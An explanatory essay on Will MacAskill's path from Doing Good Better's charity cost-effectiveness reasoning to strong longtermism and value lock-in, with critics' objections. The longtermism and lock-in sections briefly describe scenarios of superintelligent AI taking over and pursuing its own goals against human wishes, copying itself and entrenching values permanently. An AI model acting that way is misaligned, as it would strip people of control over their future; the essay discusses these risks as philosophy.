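# Will MacAskill's path from Doing Good Better to longtermism and AI risk

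## Doing Good Better and its standard of evidence (2015)

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of time and money. As a graduate student at Oxford, he began comparing charities that fight poverty in the developing world with the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 per cent of their income to the most cost-effective charities. According to the website for *Doing Good Better*, his popular 2015 guide to giving and careers, MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. He has since turned to the far future and advanced AI, and some critics hold that he abandoned the guide's standard of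 evidence. Whether they are right depends on what that standard was. Randomised trials of cheap health programmes are prominent in the book, but so are estimates that no trial could have produced.

MacAskill (2015), in *Doing good better*, presents effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find how a person can make the biggest difference. He breaks this into five questions: how many people an action helps and by how much, whether another action would do more good, whether the area already gets enough attention, what would happen without the action, and how likely the action is to succeed and how good success would be.

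The last of these calls for expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill explains it through travel, in a passage that appears among Goodreads' *Doing Good Better Quotes*. An hour's driving carries about a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash. For a twenty-year-old with sixty years, or about 31.5 million minutes, left to live, that risk shortens life by an average of about three minutes. An hour on a motorbike shortens it by an average of three hours and forty-five minutes. These averages let people compare risks, and the same calculation lets them compare a safe way of helping with a gamble. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared the certainty of saving one life with a 1 per cent chance of saving 110. The gamble saves 1.1 lives in expectation, so it is worth slightly more to someone who cares that good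 things happen and not about being the one who makes the difference.

### The roundabout and the worms

The book opens with the failure of the PlayPump, a playground roundabout that pumped groundwater as children spun it. Trevor Field, a South African advertising man, bought the patent, won a World Bank award in 2000 and attracted the support of Steve Case, the head of AOL, and Laura Bush, then First Lady. By 2009 his charity had installed 1,800 pumps in four countries. Then UNICEF and a Swiss development consultancy each published a damning report. Pumping takes constant force, so children soon tired of it, and village women often ended up pushing the roundabout themselves. An ordinary hand pump delivered 1,300 litres an hour, five times as much as a PlayPump, at a quarter of the PlayPump's $14,000 price. On those figures, a dollar spent on hand pumps bought about twenty times the pumping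 capacity.

MacAskill's contrast is the work of the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster. Kremer urged a Dutch charity in Kenya to run a randomised controlled trial: of fourteen schools, seven would get the charity's programme and seven would carry on as before. Testing one measure after another, he found that extra textbooks helped only the strongest pupils, while flip charts and additional teachers made no discernible difference. Treating children for intestinal worms, which costs pennies, cut absence by 25 per cent. Every $100 bought ten additional years of school attendance, spread across all the pupils, or a day for about five cents. When Kremer's colleagues traced the children ten years later, the treated ones were working 3.4 hours more a week and earning 20 per cent more. (In 2015 MacAskill wrote that nobody had applied such trials to development before Kremer. MacAskill,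 in *Updated References & Errata*, his notes for the tenth-anniversary edition, softens this to "rarely" and cites a family planning project in Bangladesh in the 1970s.)

The book's reputation for hard evidence owes much to these stories, yet only the Kenyan one needed a control group. Visiting the PlayPumps, measuring their flow and asking villagers what they thought was enough to expose the problem. MacAskill's point is that donors rarely learn when a charity has achieved nothing, whereas a shopper soon notices that a silk shirt is really polyester. Somebody therefore has to check a charity's results, which requires an outcome that can be observed.

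### Putting numbers on good

To compare outcomes of different kinds MacAskill uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), one year of life in full health. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of the book for the *London Review of Books*, goes through an example. A year with AIDS counts as 0.5 QALYs without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them; a year of blindness counts as 0.4. Suppose the drugs improve five years that a 40-year-old patient would have lived anyway and add five more:

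(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs

Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 adds 0.6 QALYs a year for fifty years, or 30 in total, which is more than four times the 6.5 from the alternative. The weights come from surveys, and Srinivasan points out that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. A gap of that size would not change the result here, but it could easily reverse a closer comparison.

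MacAskill also uses surveys and economic theory to estimate how much further money goes among the very poor. Economists find that each doubling of income goes with the same rise in self-reported life satisfaction, whatever the starting point. If that holds for individuals, the benefit of one more dollar is inversely proportional to income. A typical American worker earns $28,000 and an extremely poor Indian farmer $220, so the dollar would benefit the farmer about 127 times as much. MacAskill rounds down and calls the result the 100x Multiplier, meaning that people in rich countries should expect to be able to benefit others at least a hundred times as much as they can benefit themselves. He got this figure without a trial, by assuming that the correlation between income and reported satisfaction shows what extra income would do for a person, although he adds that other methods support the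 conclusion at least as well.

Two further habits come from economics. One is to think at the margin. Doctors in rich countries save many lives, but one more doctor saves few, because colleagues already do the urgent work. The other is to think counterfactually, measuring the good a person does as the difference between what happens and what would have happened without them. Srinivasan combines the two in a comparison of careers. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over forty years, but a replacement would have saved most of those people. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-coated bednets, gives $2 million over the same period. At the book's figure of $3,400 per life saved, that would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died.

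The cost of saving a life has since risen. In his notes for the new edition, which draw on the charity evaluator GiveWell, MacAskill puts it at $4,200 on average across top-rated charities and $5,100 for bednets. Both figures are above the $4,000 benchmark that he and the philosopher Hilary Greaves use in their argument about the far future. At $5,100 per life, the financier would save about 390 people, a third fewer than before, but the recommendation is unchanged.

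Counterfactuals are harder to estimate than prices. MacAskill used to argue that a donor who goes into banking adds no harm, since somebody else would have taken the job. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours had backed away from this argument, because there is good economic reason to think that an extra applicant increases the number of bankers.

These calculations give no weight to personal ties. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, a debilitating condition, and had hugged the patients. He decided against giving to the hospital's main charitable backer because he could help people more elsewhere, and because it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem first-hand. Srinivasan replies that friendships and families are arbitrary in the same way, and that a person should console a bereaved friend because it is her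 friend who is in distress, however much good she has done elsewhere. Srinivasan is objecting to the book's impartiality, and better data would not settle that disagreement.

### Long shots

In the book, earning money to give it away is the safe choice. But Simpson (2016), in *Moral Renegades*, quotes MacAskill as warning that "we shouldn't dismiss more speculative or high-risk activities out of hand", because their impact can be enormous. MacAskill's example is Laura Brown, who studied philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) at Oxford and wants to enter Parliament to steer public money towards effective aid. He calculates that politically ambitious PPE students have historically had a one-in-thirty chance of becoming an MP. Using this figure and an estimate of the resources an MP controls, he puts the expected value of her attempt at £8 million, enough to justify the career over the alternatives.

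The ingredients of such a figure are easiest to see in 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, which sets out a calculation of the same kind step by step:

- The British government's budget in 2013 was £720 billion.
- Policy determines half of spending, and MPs and ministers have an eighth of the influence on policy. That gives them a sixteenth of the budget, or £45 billion.
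- PPE graduates hold a sixth of this influence, and one capable, motivated graduate holds a fiftieth of the graduates' share. That leaves £150 million.
- Political influence is harder to direct than one's own money, so the final step keeps only between a twentieth and a half of the sum: £7.5 million to £75 million.

The one-sixth figure comes from counting PPE graduates in Parliament and the cabinet. The one-eighth figure is closer to a hunch. The author found no credible research in brief searches, so halved the politicians' share three times to allow for voters, other players in party politics and officials. 80,000 Hours calls the whole estimate extremely coarse and says it could be off by a factor of ten or more. In his notes for the new edition, MacAskill corrects Laura's expected impact from £5.7 million to £5.92 million (2 per cent of £296 million). This 4 per cent change is far smaller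 than the possible error in this kind of estimate.

MacAskill acknowledges this, but he argues, in a line Simpson also quotes, that people choose better by attempting such assessments than by "simply throwing up our hands" and picking at random. Simpson points out that a Marxist with good reason to think that overhauling capitalism would do immense good could appeal to the same principle, and that the tiny odds of a successful revolution would not be enough to rule the project out.

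MacAskill reasons about climate change in a similar way. In another passage on Goodreads, he writes that even without proof that humans were warming the planet, the possibility alone would warrant action. His updated notes cite a 5 per cent chance of warming above 5.7°C by 2100 under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's highest-emission scenario. So the idea that a modest probability of something terrible can justify effort now is already in the 2015 book.

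The book has no chapter on AI. Chapter ten, the only one devoted to comparing causes, has poverty and climate change in its title, and its updated notes revise the figures on cancer, malaria, American poverty, migration and factory farming but have no entry on AI. In that chapter, MacAskill ranks causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. American criminal justice reform is among the candidates, though a reviewer for Giving What We Can doubted that it was as tractable as work on extreme poverty. In *Effective Altruism*, a later essay, MacAskill recommends the same framework for causes that QALYs can't capture, such as animal welfare and political change. The strength of the evidence is one of several considerations under tractability, so a problem with thin evidence can still rank high if it is big and neglected enough. One of the essay's three sample causes is existential risk, the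 risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change and a man-made pandemic.

### The "robot apocalypse"

Srinivasan's first complaint is that "the more uncertain the figures, the less useful the calculation". Donors can learn something from a price per life that they couldn't learn from common sense. But they don't need a model to know that the American prison system needs fixing, and nobody can put a credible probability on transforming society. As effective altruists move from bednets to politics, she argues, they end up doing what seems best to them, like everyone else.

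She worries more that the method can give people the answers they want. Her evidence is a 2015 conference at Google's headquarters, where, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews, existential risk dominated much of the programme. The argument she reports there comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimates that perhaps 10⁵² people could live in the future. If that figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and somebody can cut the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, Srinivasan reports that the expected benefit is a hundred billion times that of saving a billion people alive today. (Multiplied out, her inputs give 10³⁰ expected lives, which is larger still.) She therefore asks why anyone would buy bednets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". She is writing about the movement and not MacAskill's text, but he made the same kind of calculation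 for Laura Brown, with a far larger probability and a far smaller benefit. Srinivasan was not surprised that the technology investors Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were paying for such research, since people like to believe that their own work matters enormously.

A member of the movement replied to Srinivasan on its online forum that the people around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had started with global poverty or, in GiveWell's case, American education as well. Hardly any had a background in computing, the member wrote, and they came to support AI safety research only after several years of engaging with the arguments for it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* similarly describes how the organization began in 2009 with the scale of global poverty and now puts AI first. Both accounts come from insiders, but the order of events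 is not in doubt, and it counts against the idea that the founders were flattering their own profession. It is a weaker defense of the donors Srinivasan named, who had made their fortunes in technology.

The same writer largely agreed with her about uncertain figures, saying that effective altruism might well contribute less to complex problems than it first appears to, though its contribution could still be substantial. To decide whether to work on changing an economic system, the writer proposed multiplying the value of the new system by the probability of bringing it about, but granted that the result would be very hard to calculate.

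## The case for strong longtermism (2019 to 2025)

In his next major argument, MacAskill again asked how to do the most good with limited resources, the question behind *Doing Good Better*, but he counted the good over a longer period. He worked on the argument at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for philosophers and economists. His co-author, Hilary Greaves, directed the institute from its founding in 2017 until 2022, according to the author note for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection she edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

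Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, set out what they called the longtermism paradigm. It holds that all of an action's consequences matter, not only the direct ones, and that a given harm or benefit matters equally whenever and wherever it happens. One of their examples is a school deworming programme, the kind of project MacAskill had held up as a model in 2015. They wrote that a full evaluation should count not only the treated children's health and schooling but also their later lives and the effects on untreated children, population size, economic growth and local politics.

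Kremer's trial in Kenya could measure school attendance and, ten years later, wages, but no trial could trace a programme's effects on politics and population over centuries. If those effects matter just as much, and civilisation may last for millions of years, trials may be unable to measure most of what is at stake in a choice. The institute made this idea its main research focus because it seemed plausible, would radically change priorities if correct, and had received little attention. MacAskill already counted scale and neglectedness among his tests for choosing a cause.

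### From a wide class of decisions to the most important ones

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. Strong longtermism is the further claim that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future. Greaves and MacAskill applied the stronger view to "a wide class of decision situations" in the first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, from September 2019. They argued that in all of these situations, the best option is one of a fairly small set of options with the best long-run effects. Anyone evaluating an action could therefore often begin by ignoring its effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and short-run effects would be "little more than tie-breakers".

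Critics took this as permission to ignore the suffering of everyone now alive, and to keep doing so forever, since there will always be a next thousand years. The second version, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), drops the passage and limits the thesis to "the most important decision situations facing agents today". It considers three: a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual doing the same, and an individual choosing a career. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in these cases any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after the first century or so than during it. They stress that this doesn't mean near-term benefits are small. In a footnote, they deny that long-run gains would justify atrocities, partly because there is nearly always a less brutal way to achieve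 the same gains. For example, they write that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

The new wording leaves out most decisions that people make, such as a health ministry's choice between two cancer drugs. Greaves and MacAskill say only that far-future effects might dominate such choices too. They were less careful about scope in a shorter companion essay with Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, which claims that long-run impact matters most "in many situations". Greaves later returned to the gap between these claims in a paper with Tarsney. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* holds that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and it reaches no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

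Greaves and MacAskill also move from what would be best to what people ought to do. They argue that when the stakes are very high, and the best option violates no serious moral constraint and requires no great sacrifice, a person ought to choose something close to that option. This argument fits a donor who has already decided how much to give and is only choosing where, but it fits less neatly when a society is deciding how much to give up for its descendants. They say only that rich countries are nowhere near any plausible limit on that sacrifice.

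Oxford University Press published the paper in September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. The large revisions were already in the 2021 version, and the chapter keeps that version's replies to critics, some almost word for word.

### The benchmark and the size of the future

The argument requires an upper limit on near-term good and a far-future project that exceeds it. Greaves and MacAskill base the limit on bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They exclude any effects bednets have on the distant future. They also grant that some more speculative project might do more near-term good than bednets, so they are comparing a well-evidenced near-term option with speculative far-future ones. They respond that even a much higher benchmark would leave the result largely unaffected.

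On the other side of the comparison is the expected number of future lives. The 2019 version used 10¹⁵. By 2021 there are three figures:

- The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives a century.
- The low estimate, 10¹⁸, is what a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would contribute.
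- The main estimate is 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable figure is at least this high, since even a 0.01 per cent chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way would add 10³².

The figures are averages, so scenarios with very large populations dominate them. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the average, while a tiny chance of a galactic civilisation multiplies it many times over. Greaves and MacAskill offer the two smaller estimates for readers who don't want the case to depend on such remote possibilities.

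All this assumes that a benefit doesn't lose value merely by coming later. They concede that the argument fails with even a modest discount on future well-being. At 1 per cent a year and with a steady population, well-being after the first century would make up little more than a third of the discounted total, however long history lasted. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent favoured a rate of zero or very close to it.

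A vast future should influence a donor's decisions only if the donor can affect it. The effects of most actions may fade to nothing in expectation, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this "washing-out hypothesis" holds for many decisions. Their answer relies on persistent states (called attractor states in the 2019 version), which are conditions of the world that, once they begin, should last for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, and someone can shift the odds between them, the effect of that action won't fade, because the state preserves it.

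Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would not evolve a second time. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. The other case is rule by artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Such a system could copy itself without limit, so its goals might govern civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted. It could gain power through an AI takeover and pursue its own goals against human wishes, or a dictator could use it to crush all opposition and then leave it in charge with the same ideology. MacAskill discusses the danger of such a dictator at length in his 2022 book.

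### Why AI carries the argument

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1 per cent or more. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. On the restricted estimate of future lives, the sum runs:

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for $1 billion

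one in 100,000 ÷ 10 million = one in a trillion, for each $100

one in a trillion × 10¹⁴ lives = 100 lives

They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics. Finding any remaining asteroids more than 10 km across would cost up to $1.2 billion. The chance of such an asteroid striking this century is one in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut this risk by a twentieth. For pandemics, they assume a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction over a century and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower it by a hundredth. The table gives the lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

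| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger population estimates, all three projects are more cost-effective than bednets. On the smallest, asteroid work is far less cost-effective than bednets and pandemic work slightly less. At MacAskill's updated price of $5,100 per life, $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.02 lives, roughly the same as pandemic work. Only AI work is clearly more cost-effective, by a factor of 4,000, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. A reader who picks the smallest population to avoid speculating about space therefore ends up relying on the most speculative of the three projects.

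Greaves and MacAskill can point to surveys for only one of the two inputs to the AI figure, the 0.1 per cent risk. One survey asked 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 per cent, fifty times higher. They cite nothing for the other input, the claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. In 2019 they had asked readers to suppose that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 per cent. The 2021 version gets the same number by multiplying the two inputs.

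Greaves and MacAskill also use AI to answer an objection from "person-affecting" views of ethics, which hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, extinction may deprive nobody of anything, because the people who would have lived never exist. They reply that an AI-run future would probably have many inhabitants, whose lives could go well or badly. Improving those lives is worthwhile on most views of population ethics, even for someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good.

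That reply is hard to combine with the smallest population estimate, which gives no weight to digital minds. In many takeover scenarios, the inhabitants would be almost entirely AIs. If AIs can't be conscious, a takeover that eliminated humans would amount to extinction, and the person-affecting objection would apply again. The reply would then work only for the danger of humans living under a permanent tyranny, which is only part of the risk included in the 0.1 per cent.

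The case also depends on how little anyone was spending on the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill note that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, gave under $30 million a year to it, a 2020 figure. They call neglectedness "crucial to the argument" and aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted a tenth of its income to the best long-term projects. Each additional billion should achieve less than the one before, but on the smallest population estimate, returns would have to fall 4,000-fold before bednets did as much good per dollar.

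### Numbers without data

GiveWell's figure for bednets comes from measured costs and death rates, while the AI figure comes from judgement. Critics of the 2019 version objected that multiplying both in the same way hides this difference. They argued that if invented inputs are allowed, a long-term project can be made to beat any charity. One of the paper's own examples shows how easily this happens. Greaves and MacAskill supposed a 1 per cent chance of a world government within a century. They also supposed that $1 billion of grants would raise well-being under that government by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement would last until civilisation ended. With 10¹⁵ people to come, a $10,000 share of those grants is worth 100 lives, compared with about three if the money went to bednets.

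Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with this objection. They answer it by asking what somebody would have to believe for the argument to fail. Suppose that only 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 per cent of that risk. Then $100 spent on reducing the risk would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same sum spent on bednets. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable.

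A sceptic needn't go as far as Greaves and MacAskill's example, which makes AI spending 100,000 times less effective than their own estimate. A 4,000-fold cut would be enough to favour bednets. Somebody who accepts 10¹⁴ future lives and the 0.1 per cent risk could still prefer bednets if they thought $1 billion would prevent fewer than one catastrophe in 400,000. That is a pessimistic view of safety research, but no data rule it out, and Greaves and MacAskill agree that the matter is contentious.

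Some critics object more radically that the expected number of future people is undefined, because infinitely many futures are possible and there is no natural way to weigh one against another. But the same argument would rule out forecasts about tomorrow, which also has infinitely many possible versions. Forecasters manage by grouping possibilities into a few broad classes, such as futures in which humanity survives the century and futures in which it doesn't. The probabilities of those classes still have to be estimated, so the sceptic's doubts about the inputs remain.

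The choice of population figure alone changes the AI estimate by a factor of ten billion, which is far larger than the uncertainty in 80,000 Hours' estimate of a politician's influence.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is the worry that we cannot tell, even in expectation, whether an action makes the far future better or worse. In its simplest form, it applies to everything people do. Even a trip to the shops can change who is born centuries later, and nobody can foresee whether the change will be for the better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that because these effects are so unpredictable, they cancel out in expectation when someone compares two such trips. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

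Considerations that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity because the benefits of science had never occurred to them. People today may be in the same position. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational person can act only on what she knows, and that she can add a catch-all possibility to her calculation for whatever she has missed.

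She still has to put a value on the catch-all, and Greaves and MacAskill give no method for doing so. Zero would be right if unforeseen harms and benefits were likely to balance. New technologies have a history of causing unexpected harm, which is a reason to choose a negative value. But people may notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, which is a reason to choose a positive one. If what she has missed could outweigh everything she has counted, an estimate of 100 lives per $100 gives her little guidance.

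For anyone who doubts every current project, Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into better ones, or investing the money until a good opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the gifts had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia. They say that to defeat the argument, a critic would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile project exists now or ever will. This answers the objection that today's projects are too weak. It is less convincing for someone who can't tell good long-run effects from bad, because she has no more reason to trust what later generations will do with the money.

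A donor might also dislike uncertainty for its own sake, and prefer to bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist with this preference should care about the uncertainty in the state of the world, not in her own contribution. Preparing for pandemics needn't make humanity's prospects more uncertain. MacAskill's earlier case for gambling on saving 110 lives relied on the same distinction.

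### Very small chances

Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the near certainty of a large one because the gamble has a higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for sure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble is worth a thousand times more in expectation, yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the thousand die and save no one. They consider this problem one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

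Their first reply is that avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. They use a sequence of gambles, devised by the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, in which each gamble has a very slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical choice, and avoiding it means holding that, at some step, no increase in the prize, however huge, can make up for a minute drop in the odds.

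They also doubt that the chances are small enough to be a problem. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against much smaller risks, such as the about one-in-a-million chance of dying while cycling 35 miles or driving 500.

An individual donor's chance is far smaller. If $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance, a $10,000 donation buys one in ten billion. (The 2021 text gives the larger sum here as $10 billion, but that would make the donor's chance one in a hundred billion, which doesn't match the stated result.) Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, ten times the donor's chance, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this is why people wear one on short trips. Laura Brown's chance of entering Parliament, the long shot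 in *Doing Good Better*, was more than 300 million times greater than the donor's.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry may be sound for a single donor even if it fails for a society. They lean towards dismissing it in both cases, because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. Treating the two cases differently is also awkward. A hundred thousand people giving $10,000 each would raise the full $1 billion, so if the joint project is reasonable, it is hard to see why each contribution to it should be fanatical.

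## Value lock-in and AI in What We Owe the Future (2022)

*What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill published in August 2022, makes the longtermist case to general readers with far less arithmetic than his paper with Greaves. Extinction was the paper's clearest example of a lasting effect, but in the book MacAskill worries at least as much that humanity will survive and get stuck with bad values, most likely through AI.

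### A weaker thesis

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, lists the three premises of the book's argument: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill supports the first with the example of a hiker who drops glass on a trail. If a child will cut herself on it, the harm is just as bad whether it happens in a week or in a century. On the second premise, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive now.

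MacAskill concludes in the book that improving the far future should be among society's main moral priorities today. He told 80,000 Hours that he stopped short of strong longtermism, which would make it the most important one, because he is much more confident of the weaker claim and because the difference hardly matters in practice while society devotes perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources to the long term (a figure he admitted to picking out of the air). He said he would be very happy with 1 per cent.

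Plant replies that even the weaker conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Plant argues that to show something is a priority, MacAskill would have to compare it with alternatives such as global poverty, as he and Greaves did with bednets.

Plant also denies that the premises are uncontroversial. Most people of the far future are hypothetical, since their existence depends on what we do, so the person-affecting objection to the 2021 paper arises again. Today's policies also change who is born later, so they can't make life better for any particular person in the far future, only replace one set of people with another. MacAskill answers that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, whoever enjoys it, but Plant points out that this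 theory is disputed. MacAskill's earlier reply with Greaves, that we can also improve the future for whoever does live in it, still assumes that a world of happy people is better than a world of different, unhappy ones, but far fewer philosophers would object to that assumption.

MacAskill calls such improvements "trajectory changes" and distinguishes them from preventing extinction or collapse. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, he estimates that the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. If that best future is worth 100, saving civilisation from certain extinction gains less than 1, while turning an average surviving civilisation into the best one gains more than 99. Trajectory changes therefore have about a hundred times the potential upside, though MacAskill adds that it is often less clear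 how to bring them about.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

To compare long-term effects, MacAskill and Aron Vallinder devised a measure that multiplies three quantities:

- Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts.
- Persistence is how long it lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time for which the world would otherwise have been without it.

In *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill asks what would have happened if a person had chosen a different career. Contingency applies the same counterfactual question to outcomes over centuries. The product of significance, persistence and contingency serves as the measure of scale in his usual ranking of causes.

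His main historical example is the abolition of slavery. Its significance is clear, since in many agricultural societies 10 to 20 per cent of people were enslaved, and MacAskill cites an estimate that well over three-quarters of humanity lived in slavery, serfdom or some other bondage at the end of the eighteenth century. The dispute is over whether abolition might never have happened. MacAskill argues that abolitionist feeling barely existed outside Britain, France and the United States. In the Netherlands, arguably the first modern economy, petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures, and he thinks the Industrial Revolution could easily have happened there. He says few historians now believe that economic forces made abolition inevitable, and he considers 50 per cent a reasonable guess at the chance that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery. He acknowledges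 the rival view that abolition was part of a broader trend towards liberalism, but doubts that modern technology depended on that trend either.

Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. In the movements for the rights of women, gay people and animals, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time, so he would expect abolition to have been delayed by decades. He says even a 300-year delay would be "disappointingly short-term" for a book about the next million years.

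Suppose that each year without slavery is worth one unit and that abolition lasts a million years. If abolition would otherwise have come 300 years later, its contingency is 0.0003 and the abolitionists' long-term contribution is 300 units. But if there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery would never have ended, their expected contribution is more than 10,000 units. Even a small chance that a bad practice becomes permanent can matter more than the most likely length of the delay.

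Piper, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk* under the same title, *What We Owe The Future*, calls abolition an astonishing humanitarian triumph, but one justified mostly by what it did for people already enslaved and for their children and grandchildren. Abolition alone therefore can't support MacAskill's argument, which also needs some reason to think that values could soon stop changing. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine Nero or Caligula developing advanced AI. If Roman values had governed the world from then on, and conscious machines had counted as property, most of the beings who ever lived might have been slaves.

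### How values could become permanent

Value lock-in is a point after which the values that guide civilisation stop changing for a very long time. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools and sets. He thinks ideas often follow this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

MacAskill's example is China during the Warring States era, when many schools of philosophy competed. Confucius's followers taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to authority. The Mohists, who judged actions broadly by their consequences, became experts in defending besieged cities. Confucianism won when the Han emperors adopted it as official doctrine, and it shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. By the Song dynasty, which began in 960, change was still possible but much harder. MacAskill believes the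 whole world is now in a period like the one before Confucianism won, with several moral outlooks competing and none yet dominant.

Even Confucianism eventually lost its official position. Rulers die, their successors think differently, and rivals overthrow them. MacAskill's argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a very wide range of tasks and act as an agent, could remove these causes of change. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main steps in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias:

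1. As software, an AGI could back itself up and move to new machines, so it need never die.
2. People could build AGIs that share their goals, write a detailed plan for the future into one, or perhaps "upload" their own minds and live on as software.
3. AGI could speed up technological progress so much that one organisation gained enormous power. MacAskill's comparison is the East India Company, which in effect ruled large parts of India.
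4. If one set of values became dominant everywhere, by conquest or otherwise, no competitor would be left to displace it.

MacAskill expects later generations to find serious mistakes in even today's best values, so he doesn't propose locking them in. His ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

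### Is this the hinge of history?

These arguments make the present look extraordinarily important, but MacAskill had already questioned a similar idea. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", which he had drafted by 2020, he argued against the claim that ours is the most influential time ever. Because so many centuries may still be to come, he reasoned, the chance that any particular one matters most starts out tiny, and only very strong evidence could make it likely.

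Plant sees a tension between the paper and the book. MacAskill replies in his notes to *What We Owe The Future* that the paper rejects only the claim that this is the most influential time. He thinks the case that we live at an "enormously influential" time is very strong, and explained why in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply the world economy by about 10⁸⁶, but there are only about 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years. Each atom would have to yield more than a billion billion times today's world output. Growth must therefore slow down, which makes the present pace of change a brief exception in human history. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, asks why the value people get from each atom couldn't keep rising,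 but to sustain 2 per cent growth for that long, it would have to rise beyond anything imaginable.

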